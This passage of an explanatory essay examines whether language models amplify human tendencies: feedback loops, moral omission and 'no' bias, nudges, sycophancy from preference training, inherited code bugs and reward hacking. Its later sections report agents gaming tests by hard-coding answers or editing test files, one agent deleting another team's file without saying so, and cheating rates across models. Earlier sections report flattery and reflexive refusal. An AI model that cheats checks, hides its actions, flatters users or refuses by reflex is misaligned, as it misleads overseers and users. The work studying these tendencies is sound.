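Outside policing, a model's answers can enter its training data more directly. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analysed a model that labels new examples and is then retrained on a growing dataset containing those labels. In each round, people label $m$ new examples and the model labels $k$. If a freshly trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than $\delta$, then its bias never differs from that of the original human labels by more than

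$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds there are. The theorem assumes that $\delta$ doesn't grow as the dataset does.

Suppose a model always exaggerates its data by two percentage points and supplies 80% of the new labels. The limit on its error is then five times two, or ten points. When the model's labels are ten points too high and the human labels are correct, the mixture is eight points too high. A model trained on that mixture adds two points, which brings the error back to ten. The limit falls to four points if people supply half the labels, and the formula gives no limit if they supply none.

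The decision rule largely determines $\delta$, as it did the outcome for the identical loan files. In Taori and Hashimoto's example, two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs of female healthcare workers show nurses. If a model doubles the dataset by labeling new photographs of this kind, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83% when the model always picks the most likely label, but stays at 67% when it samples labels according to their probabilities.

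In their experiments, the size of the initial exaggeration mattered a great deal:

- **Photographs of animals and objects.** Half the pictures showed dogs. After about 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half.
- **People in everyday activities.** In activities where 70% of the people were women, the first model already predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds the figure was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with half. Activities that leaned towards men became more male.
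- **Text.** A small language model that searched for the most probable continuation used 2.5 quotation marks per passage at first and 5.7 after retraining. With sampling, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

The animal classifier stayed stable even though it always gave its most likely label. Earlier research had conjectured that classifiers that fit their training labels exactly tend to behave like samplers, so that their mistakes on hard cases reproduce the mix of labels in the data. Taori and Hashimoto attribute the stability to this tendency. To get the same effect in the language model, they trained it for five times as long. Its final passages averaged only 0.8 quotation marks, but they were less coherent and repeated more of the training text.

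Sampling doesn't give patrols the same protection. The theorem assumes that the model's labels don't affect which photographs people take, but a patrol system determines which streets officers observe. The urn model samples patrols in exact proportion to its records and still produces runaway feedback when crime rates differ. Residents' reports help because, like new human labels, they come in regardless of the model's output.

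New human labels are a weaker safeguard if the people giving them have picked up the model's bias, as participants did in the experiment with faces. The labels also reflect whatever incentives the labellers work under. If a bank's officers still earn a bonus for each loan, training on their new decisions keeps the model that imitates them close to the bonus-era approval rate. Ending the bonus would help only gradually, because the old decisions remain in the data.

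## Whether language models show human tendencies more strongly than people do

A commercial chatbot first learns to imitate people by predicting text that they wrote. Its developer then trains it further, usually on examples of good replies and then with preference training, which pushes it towards outputs that human raters prefer or that another model predicts they would prefer. If the finished chatbot shows a human tendency more strongly than people do, either the initial imitation or the later training could be responsible.

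Psychologists and economists have given chatbots many of the tests they use on people. Most of these tests don't involve pay or targets, so they compare a model with people but don't trace a tendency back to an incentive.

### Doing nothing and answering "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how people and language models responded to the same dilemmas. In Study 1, a representative US sample of 285 people answered 22 dilemmas. Nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 set an action's good and bad consequences against a moral rule, such as whether to expose unethical practices. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The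 researchers asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would.

The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems. In the moral dilemmas, they had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do as much good or more. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

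The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports a second bias in Study 2, which reworded the dilemmas and included 474 people. Most of the models tended to answer "no" even when the question was changed so that "no" meant the opposite decision. Study 3 repeated the test with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The average gap between "yes" and "no" versions was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. GPT-4o was an exception to the "no" bias.

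"Amplified" fits some of these results better than others. Dolan reports that people showed neither bias in the Reddit dilemmas, so on those items the models had acquired a tendency instead of exaggerating one. The comparison group was also a cross-section of Americans, not the people who wrote the training text or the raters who judged the models' replies.

### Retests in 2026

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of omission bias from 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In the first version of one scenario, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you ask. In the second, the friend will do it unless you object. A model that answers "no" to both asking and objecting has chosen inaction twice, even though the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies in the second.

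| Model family | Inaction in both versions, smaller model | Inaction in both versions, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters) | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion) | 27.4% | 16.5% |

A model that answered at random would choose inaction twice in 25% of scenarios and action twice in another 25%, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. The smaller Gemma model leaned strongly toward inaction, choosing action twice in under 1% of scenarios. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward action, choosing it twice in 22.7% of scenarios and inaction twice in 6.3%.

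The rates also depend on which scenarios the researchers picked. Lee and colleagues kept those on which a language model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The eight models they tested averaged about 30% double inaction on these scenarios, compared with 17% on a random sample from the full pool. Because "no" always means inaction in this test, a tendency to answer "no" regardless of the question would also count as omission bias.

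Huang (2026) showed in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that this pull can be large. The study ran 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang asked whether the model approved or opposed a course of action, switched the order of the answers, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On Huang's scale, a model that always answers "no" scores −1 and a consistent one scores 0.

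Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without reasoning first. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and its position on the page for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no measurable preference for rejecting things. GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the newest models in the study, scored close to zero without reasoning, but with neutral labels it favoured whichever answer was affirmative, scoring +0.42. The newer models therefore do not all share the older chatbots' lean towards "no".

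Reasoning before answering moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero, but left some of the biases in other models. Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it. These decisions correlated well with separate ratings of how acceptable each option was (typically 0.87). Much of the bias thus seems to arise when a model has to give its decision in one word, as an automated underwriter might when it approves or refuses a loan. Huang compared answer formats within each model, so the study doesn't show whether the newest models are still more biased than people.

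### Money and medicine

The economic evidence suggests that whether language models show human tendencies more strongly than people do depends on the kind of question they are asked. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave models 16 classic questions that expose human biases. The current draft dates from January 2026, but the models tested are from 2023 and 2024.

In one pair of questions, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. A person who has just received $2,000 chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Counting the money already received, both questions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first question and gamble in the second.

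On six questions like this about preferences, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, the newer Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer that people often miss, newer and larger models answered less like people and were right more often. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. In a forecasting task, smaller models overestimated how long a change would last, as people do, while larger ones came close to the true figure.

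On questions with a right answer, the best of these models were less biased than people. On questions of taste, the counts can't show whether a model inherited a human tendency or amplified it. If 70% of people gamble and a model gambles every time, its answer is counted as typically human, even though it gambles 30 percentage points more often than people do.

The clinical study does measure how strongly GPT-4 shows one tendency. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to answer as 500 imaginary clinicians, each of whom saw ten short cases in two wordings. Petrova (2025) describes the results in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of answers when the case gave survival rates and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. This 63-point gap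 is nearly twice the 34-point gap that earlier studies found among doctors.

GPT-4 did better than doctors at interpreting positive tests. Doctors often ignore how rare a disease is, but GPT-4 correctly worked out the probability that the patient had it about 94% of the time, for both common and rare diseases. That matches the pattern in the economic questions, but GPT-4's judgments of treatments don't. It called a treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well, although the doctor's decision was the same.

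These figures are old and come from few models. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no effect of wording in the surgery case, and the doctors' figure comes from separate studies with similar cases. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's judgements of competence from faces were more biased than people's. In some prompts, the researchers told the model to rely on its instincts when unsure, which may have encouraged the bias.

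### Nudges

A nudge is a feature of a display that steers a choice without restricting it, such as a pre-ticked box. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested eight models on a game that other researchers designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to see what is in them. The published version covers 14 models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and Dolan (2026) reports its results in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*.

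| Response to the nudge | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the default basket | 88% | 99–100% (several models) |
| Follow a misleading highlight | 57% | 83–100% (most models) |
| Take a random basket suggested early | 35% | Much higher (many models) |
| Take a basket suggested late | 25% | 7–13% (some models) |

The models gave the responses that most people gave even more often than people did. In the last row, where only a quarter of people gave the response, some models gave it less often than people did. The temperature setting may explain part of this. In the 2025 version, Cherep and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.2. At that temperature, a model that had learned people's rates exactly would accept the default more than 99.9% of the time and follow the highlight about 80% of the time.

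Following nudges could even raise a model's score. The default was the basket with the most prizes in total, which was usually a good choice. When a default was offered, people averaged about 175 points and four of the eight models averaged nearly 180, mostly by accepting it. A company that looked only at results would have preferred those four models to people, but the models would have accepted a bad default just as readily.

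Showing the models 12 games that people had played made some of them search the baskets more like people, but they remained oversensitive to nudges. Extra reasoning did more to make the models behave like people, though the researchers estimated that it could make an agent 30 to 100 times more expensive to run.

### Which stage of training is responsible

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases. The version trained only to predict text had neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. That training makes Centaur the closest of the three to a behavioural clone of people making choices.

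This is the most direct evidence that imitation wasn't the cause. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases came from training the chatbot to behave in ways the company and its users considered good. A company may prefer a chatbot that recommends inaction because it expects more blame for harmful advice than for unhelpful advice. If so, the biases reflect the developer's incentive rather than the incentives of the people who wrote the training text.

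But the test covers only one family of models. A model without chatbot training may also answer almost at random, which can hide a bias. Chatbot training usually includes both imitation of good replies and preference training, and comparing the finished chatbot with the original model doesn't separate their effects.

Other results are mixed. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025) found preliminary signs of a different bias in models without any fine-tuning or human feedback. These models favoured options that had beaten their alternatives, sometimes over options with higher rewards. In contrast, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found no inherent tendency towards less varied output in models that learned from examples alone. Some models produced less varied output than their target and others produced more, and fine-tuning could bring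 both kinds closer to the target. This is consistent with the argument that the imitation objective rewards matching how often people do each thing.

### How preference training sharpens a shared taste

Preference training starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the chatbot after it has learned from examples of good replies. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward, $r(x,y)$. Training then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

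$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

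Training therefore multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with the reply's reward. This factor grows faster when $\beta$ is smaller.

Now suppose that raters like familiar text. Their reward for a reply combines its quality, $q$, with a bonus proportional to the logarithm of its original probability:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Dividing the bonus by $\beta$ and taking the exponential gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, so the solution becomes

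$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. The remaining effect is like that of a low temperature, but training has built it into the model, so sampling from the learned probabilities no longer restores the original mix.

Suppose a support model answers a billing complaint with a standard apology 60% of the time and a plain explanation 40% of the time, and raters consider the two equally good. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 5. Since $0.6^5$ is about 0.078 and $0.4^5$ is about 0.010, the trained model apologises 88% of the time.

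Raters need only a slight preference for the apology to cause this shift. The apology's extra reward is $0.4 \times \ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.16. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual account of how raters choose, the odds of preferring one reply to another are $e$ raised to the difference in their rewards, so raters pick the apology 54% of the time.

The formula applies to whole replies, so it can also make a habit more common when most workers don't share it. Suppose 40% of a model's replies are one stock sentence, and the other 60% are careful answers in 60 different wordings, each with a probability of 1%. Even if $\alpha$ only equals $\beta$, which makes the exponent 2, the stock sentence rises to 96% of replies. Support agents who paste the same closing line to beat a timer would leave this pattern in their records.

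Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters' taste for familiar text is a central reason why chatbots give less varied answers after preference training. They found that raters systematically favoured such text in the preference datasets they checked. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that raters do this even when the replies are equally correct, and that collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias. A reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would also favour familiar text.

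The researchers recover some of the variety without retraining by asking the chatbot for a range of possible answers with their probabilities. This suggests that preference training doesn't erase the less common answers. But they compare a model before and after training, and the original model may already have differed from people.

### Flattery

Raters can also favour a type of content. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same solution to flattery, which it defines as agreeing with a user's false belief. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training.) The paper proves that training increases flattery on a prompt exactly when the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is larger, on average, for replies that agree with the user than for replies that correct the user.

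The increase also depends on how often the original model agreed with the user. If the factor is three times as large for agreement as for disagreement, training will raise a 50% rate of agreement to 75%, but a 2% rate to only about 6%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the reward favours flattery. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

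The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies to choose from grew, flattery rose on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others. A version of the model with full preference training flattered users more often than the version without it. Selecting for reward thus strengthened a tendency already in the ratings, which on most prompts was towards the truth.

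Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement. A supportive reply may feel better even to a rater who knows the user is wrong, or the rater may share the user's mistake. They cite Sharma et al. (2024), who found that raters were more likely to prefer replies matching the user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. If shared mistakes matter, flattery should be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies, but Shapira and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

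### Raters are workers too

A company that removed every incentive effect from its demonstrations could still introduce a new one through its raters. Pay per item discourages raters from checking facts, and familiar or agreeable text is easy to approve quickly. The explanations above attribute raters' preference for such text to psychology, but pay could also produce or strengthen it.

Suppose raters who check the facts prefer a flattering reply to a correct one 10% of the time, while those who only glance at the replies prefer it 60% of the time. Suppose also that half of the raters only glance when paid by the hour, and 90% do when paid a fixed sum per comparison. The original model flatters users 30% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1 as before.

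| | Hourly pay | Fixed sum per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices that favour the flattering reply | 35% | 55% |
| Flattering replies from the model after training | 0.1% | 76% |

The method of pay changes the raters' choices by 20 percentage points and the model's by 76. The effect on the model is so large because training pushes it towards whichever answer the raters choose more than half the time, and the method of pay changes whether that is the truthful answer or the flattering one.

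This example uses invented numbers and relies on the reward model matching the raters exactly and on training reaching the ideal solution. Real training stops short of that solution. None of the studies of raters' tastes described here varied the raters' pay, so they provide evidence about how ratings affect the model but not about how pay affects ratings.

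## Programming: bugs, shortcuts and passing the tests

A rater has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is good, but a computer can check a program by running it. Most software teams write automated tests for this purpose and accept a change into their shared code only when the tests pass. Programmers also work to deadlines, and their managers may count how many changes they complete, so they have an incentive to do whatever gets a change accepted quickly. Coding models learn from such code. Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI, was trained on code from 54 million public projects.

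### Quick fixes and who pays for them

Programmers call such shortcuts technical debt. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) defines it as design or coding choices that put short-term speed ahead of long-term quality and make the software more expensive to maintain. For example, a programmer might paste in 50 lines from elsewhere in the project instead of reorganising the code so that both places can share them. This saves an hour, but anyone who later finds a mistake in those lines has to correct it twice.

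Programmers who take shortcuts often don't have to fix the bugs that result. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Mosolygó and others of small mistakes in Java programs. Programmers fixed their own mistakes in only 40% of cases, typically within four days. When someone else fixed the mistake, it took 136 days. The mistakes were more common where one person had written a large block of code, perhaps because they had become less attentive. A programmer whose bonus depends on finishing features has little reason to slow down to avoid a bug that a colleague will find months later.

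This is only indirect evidence that pressure causes shortcuts. Published code doesn't record the deadline its author faced, and Liu and colleagues cite research by Tufano and others showing that programmers often introduce such problems during normal development. The comparisons below test whether models repeat programmers' faults, whatever their cause, and none of them separates hurried code from unhurried code.

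### Lines that programmers got wrong

Jesse and colleagues used 16,899 faulty lines that Java programmers had written and someone had later corrected. They gave each model the code before each faulty line and compared its continuation with the known bug and fix.

| Model | Wrote the bug | Wrote the fix | Wrote neither | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (largest version) | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 2.0 |
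| Codex, with a comment based on the fix | 5,329 | 5,149 | 6,421 | 1.0 |
| Codex, with a comment based on the bug | 6,072 | 3,880 | 6,947 | 1.6 |
| CodeGen (largest version) | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.3 |

Codex wrote the bug about twice as often as the fix. Adding a comment that described the next lines improved the ratio, even when another program had generated the comment from the faulty version. The researchers read a sample of the continuations that matched neither version and judged about 90% of them wrong.

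The two-to-one ratio can't establish amplification, because a programmer had written the bug in all of these cases. Codex repeated it in 26% of them. A fair comparison would require having other programmers complete the same lines, or testing the model on ordinary code as well. The experiment can't distinguish a model that writes more of these bugs than people do from one that writes fewer. Bugs of this kind occur about once in 1,600 lines. If a model repeated that one bug 26% of the time and added a new bug to one in every 1,000 of the other lines, it would average about 1.9 bugs per 1,600 lines, nearly twice as many as people. If it added one in every 5,000 lines, it would average about 0.6.

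### Bugs the models had seen

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, investigated whether models write these bugs because they saw them in training. They searched for both versions of the same 16,899 lines in the Stack v2, a public collection that supplied all or much of the code used to train the models they studied. They tested three sizes of StarCoder2, the largest with 15 billion parameters, and two smaller models, Mellum and SmolLM3.

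The researchers then had each model write five continuations for every case, at a temperature of 0.8. They also compared the probabilities the model gave to the words and symbols ("tokens") in each version. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 favoured the fix on two of these measures. One is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the line's tokens, and the other is the probability of the least likely token.

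| Version in the training data | Cases | Average number of changes to the project before the fix | Fix favoured, by average token | Fix favoured, by least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 2,335 (14%) | 6,373 | 62% | 68% |
| Neither | 11,286 (67%) | 4,735 | 57% | 76% |
| Both | 2,169 (13%) | 9,328 | 51% | 73% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 (7%) | 14,152 | 44% | 78% |

When writing code, the models produced the bug far more often than the fix in all four groups. This tendency was strongest when only the bug had appeared in training and weakest when neither version had. Training on only the fix made StarCoder2 slightly more likely to write it but made little or no difference to SmolLM3.

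In every group, the fix scored better than the bug on the least-likely-token measure. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that a model "knows" the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug. A simpler explanation is that the bug is the more probable line overall, even though its least likely token is less probable than the fix's. A model writes a line one token at a time, so its chance of writing the whole line is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Suppose the three tokens of a fix each have a probability of 0.5, while those of the bug have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The fix scores better on the measure, 0.5 against 0.3. But the model writes the fix with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, and the bug with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.3$, or 24.3%, which is almost twice as often.

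The least-likely-token measure also favoured the fix more often when the model had seen only the bug (78%) than when it had seen only the fix (68%). This makes the measure a doubtful guide to what the model learned from those lines. Length may explain part of the difference, since a longer line has more chances to include an unlikely token. The fix was the longer version in 59% of cases where the model had seen only the fix, and in 48% of cases where it had seen only the bug.

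### Did the models exaggerate the bugs?

When the training data contained only one version of the code, that version was the fix about twice as often as the bug. The models still wrote more bugs than fixes. This looks like more than amplification, because it reverses the balance in the data.

But the search recorded only whether a version was present, not how many times it appeared, and some passages appeared dozens or hundreds of times. The models also wrote more bugs than fixes when neither version was in the collection, which memorizing those lines can't explain. The faulty lines may resemble common code elsewhere. They also once looked right to a programmer, so any model that has learned how programmers write may assign them a high probability.

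The claim that seeing a bug in training makes a model more likely to write it is better supported, but not certain, because bugs were not assigned to the training data at random. Those that appeared there without their fixes had lasted more than twice as long as the average bug. A bug that looks natural may go unnoticed for longer, which gives it more time to enter the training data, but a model might also be more likely to write such a bug without having seen it. In the earlier study, the bugs that Codex repeated had also taken longer to fix, with a median of 265 changes to the project, compared with 106 for those where Codex wrote the fix.

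If long-lived bugs do enter training data more often, incentives could affect what models learn without making anyone write worse code. A company that rewards new features but not maintenance leaves bugs in place longer, so its published code contains more of them.

The results also varied with the type of mistake. When the mistake was a wrong number and Mellum had seen only the fix, it favoured the fix in 87 cases and the bug in 31, judging by the average token. When it had seen only the bug, it favoured the fix in 56 cases and the bug in 102. The surrounding code often doesn't show whether a time limit should be 30 seconds or 60, so a model has little except what it has seen to go on. But for wrong operators, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, all the models favoured the fix whichever version they had seen.

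The study covered one programming language and counted only exact matches, and its models are small by current standards. Models can also write bugs they did not learn from human code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 126 studies and identifies flawed human code as one source of bugs, alongside limitations of the models themselves, such as misunderstanding what a program is for.

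### Agents and people on real projects

Newer coding agents write whole changes and submit them for review as "pull requests", just as people do. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared the two. They measured duplication in 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, by checking whether each new function did the same job as an existing one. A pull request's score is

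$$\max_{f \in F_{\text{new}}}\ \max_{g \in F_{\text{base}}}\ \cos\big(\mathbf{v}(f), \mathbf{v}(g)\big)$$

where $F_{\text{new}}$ contains the functions it adds and $F_{\text{base}}$ those already in the project. The vector $\mathbf{v}(f)$ is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent what function $f$ does, and the cosine is close to 1 when two functions do nearly the same thing. The score is therefore the similarity of the closest match.

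Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and people's 0.15. In a larger set of 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, agents and people added similar amounts of code, averaging 23.8 and 23.0 lines, and very few changes by either were highly complex. But people deleted an average of 25.5 lines, compared with 16.6 for agents.

This shows a difference between agents and people, but they didn't do the same tasks. Because only the closest match is scored, a pull request that adds many functions is also more likely to get a high score. The result also doesn't show that agents learned duplication from hurried programmers. An agent may instead duplicate a function because it didn't search for the existing one, which someone who has worked on the project for years might remember.

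Reviewers didn't seem to mind the duplicated code in agents' pull requests. Their comments on those requests expressed less anger and disgust than their comments on people's. If a company trains its next model on accepted changes, duplicated code that reviewers overlook will end up in the training data.

Liu and colleagues studied 302,600 accepted code changes that five AI assistants had made to 6,299 projects. They checked the code before and after each change with software that detects common problems. About 9.1% of the changes introduced at least one problem, with rates ranging from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

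The assistants also fixed 439,817 "code smells", which are faults that make code harder to maintain, while introducing 432,748. This small net improvement is uncertain, because the method counted a problem as fixed whenever it disappeared, but as introduced only if it was on a line that the assistant had changed. The assistants introduced more errors that could make a program fail than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. In a manual check, about 86% of the reported problems were real.

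Liu and colleagues deliberately left out a human comparison because programmers often use AI without recording it, which makes a reliable sample of purely human code hard to find. Their figures therefore can't show whether agents take shortcuts more often than people. Liu and colleagues cite He et al. (2025), who found that projects adopting the coding assistant Cursor worked faster for a while but had a lasting increase in code complexity. However, He et al. studied people working with an assistant, not a model working alone.

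### Giving agents the tasks people did

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a study designed to make the missing comparison, between agents' and programmers' solutions to the same problems. It is a registered report, which sets out a study's methods and hypotheses before the researchers have results. The researchers plan to take problems that programmers fixed before 2021, when little published code came from AI, and restore each project to its state just before the fix. They will give an agent the description of the problem and the old code, but not the programmer's solution. They will then measure technical debt in both versions, and they expect the agents to add more than the programmers did.

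This would compare agents with people on the same cases, as a test of amplification requires. But the original fixes have been public for years, so the models may reproduce them from their training data. The study also won't measure pressure directly. However, its dataset covers 63,586 software releases, so the researchers could check whether people's fixes contain more technical debt just before a release, and whether agents' fixes resemble those rushed ones.

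### When passing the tests becomes the model's own reward

The most common code smell in the study by Liu and colleagues was a catch-all error handler, with 41,374 examples. In one, Claude Code wrote code that loads a file and, if anything goes wrong, carries on without reporting it. A programmer in a hurry might do the same, because a program that hides its errors appears to work. The model may have copied this habit, or it may have learned it in later training that rewarded programs for running without crashing.

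That later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Behavioural cloning makes a shortcut more likely only if people took it, but reinforcement learning can do so even if no programmer ever used it, as long as it passes the check. The US standards agency NIST warns that developers must design training tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

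The formula for preference training also applies here, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. Suppose a model that has only imitated programmers cheats in 5 of every 100 attempts, by writing the tests' expected answers directly into the program. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, then scales the probabilities to add up to 100%, so almost no failures remain.

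| Task | Honest passes before training | Cheating passes before training | Honest failures before training | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| Hard | 10% | 5% | 85% | 33% |
| Nearly impossible | 1% | 5% | 94% | 83% |

Cheating and honest success earn the same reward in this example, so training doesn't favour one over the other. Cheating grows because it replaces honest failure. The same rare shortcut therefore becomes only slightly more common on easy tasks, but becomes the main behaviour on tasks that the model can hardly ever do properly. If cheating were detected and earned no reward, training would almost eliminate it, even on the hardest task. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution described here, and a shortcut that works on many tasks may be easier to learn than honest methods that differ from task to task.

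*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming tasks where they could cheat in this way or by editing the test files. A language model judge detected clear cases well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. So tests alone, even hidden ones, may be a weak check.

An agent can also respond to an incentive in its instructions, or copy a shortcut it has just seen, without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) experimented with six leading models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before agents could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The incentive was explicit, unlike the unrecorded deadlines behind programmers' code, but the result suggests that an example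 of successful cheating can have a large effect on a model that rarely cheats when working alone.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Cheating on tests is common among recent models, but its frequency varies widely. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer-security tasks, and all five cheated. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of tasks. Because different tests give different rates, the most useful comparison tests many models on the same tasks.

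Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

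The table combines figures from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
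| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. All of these models presumably learned from much the same public code, including its human shortcuts. If imitation largely determined how often a model cheats, the rates should be fairly close. The spread suggests that later training matters more, including which tasks a company rewards and how well its checks detect cheating. Google's models support this, because their rates range from 8.0% to 62.8% even though models from one company probably share more data than models from rival companies.

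But the companies don't train their models on identical data, and they may filter it differently. The models also differ in ability, and the example of easy and hard tasks showed that the same training can produce very different amounts of cheating depending on how often a model can succeed honestly. A stronger model might cheat less because it seldom needs to. To isolate the effect of later training, a company would have to start with one model that had only imitated people, train some copies with strict checks and others with lax ones, and test them all on the same scenarios.

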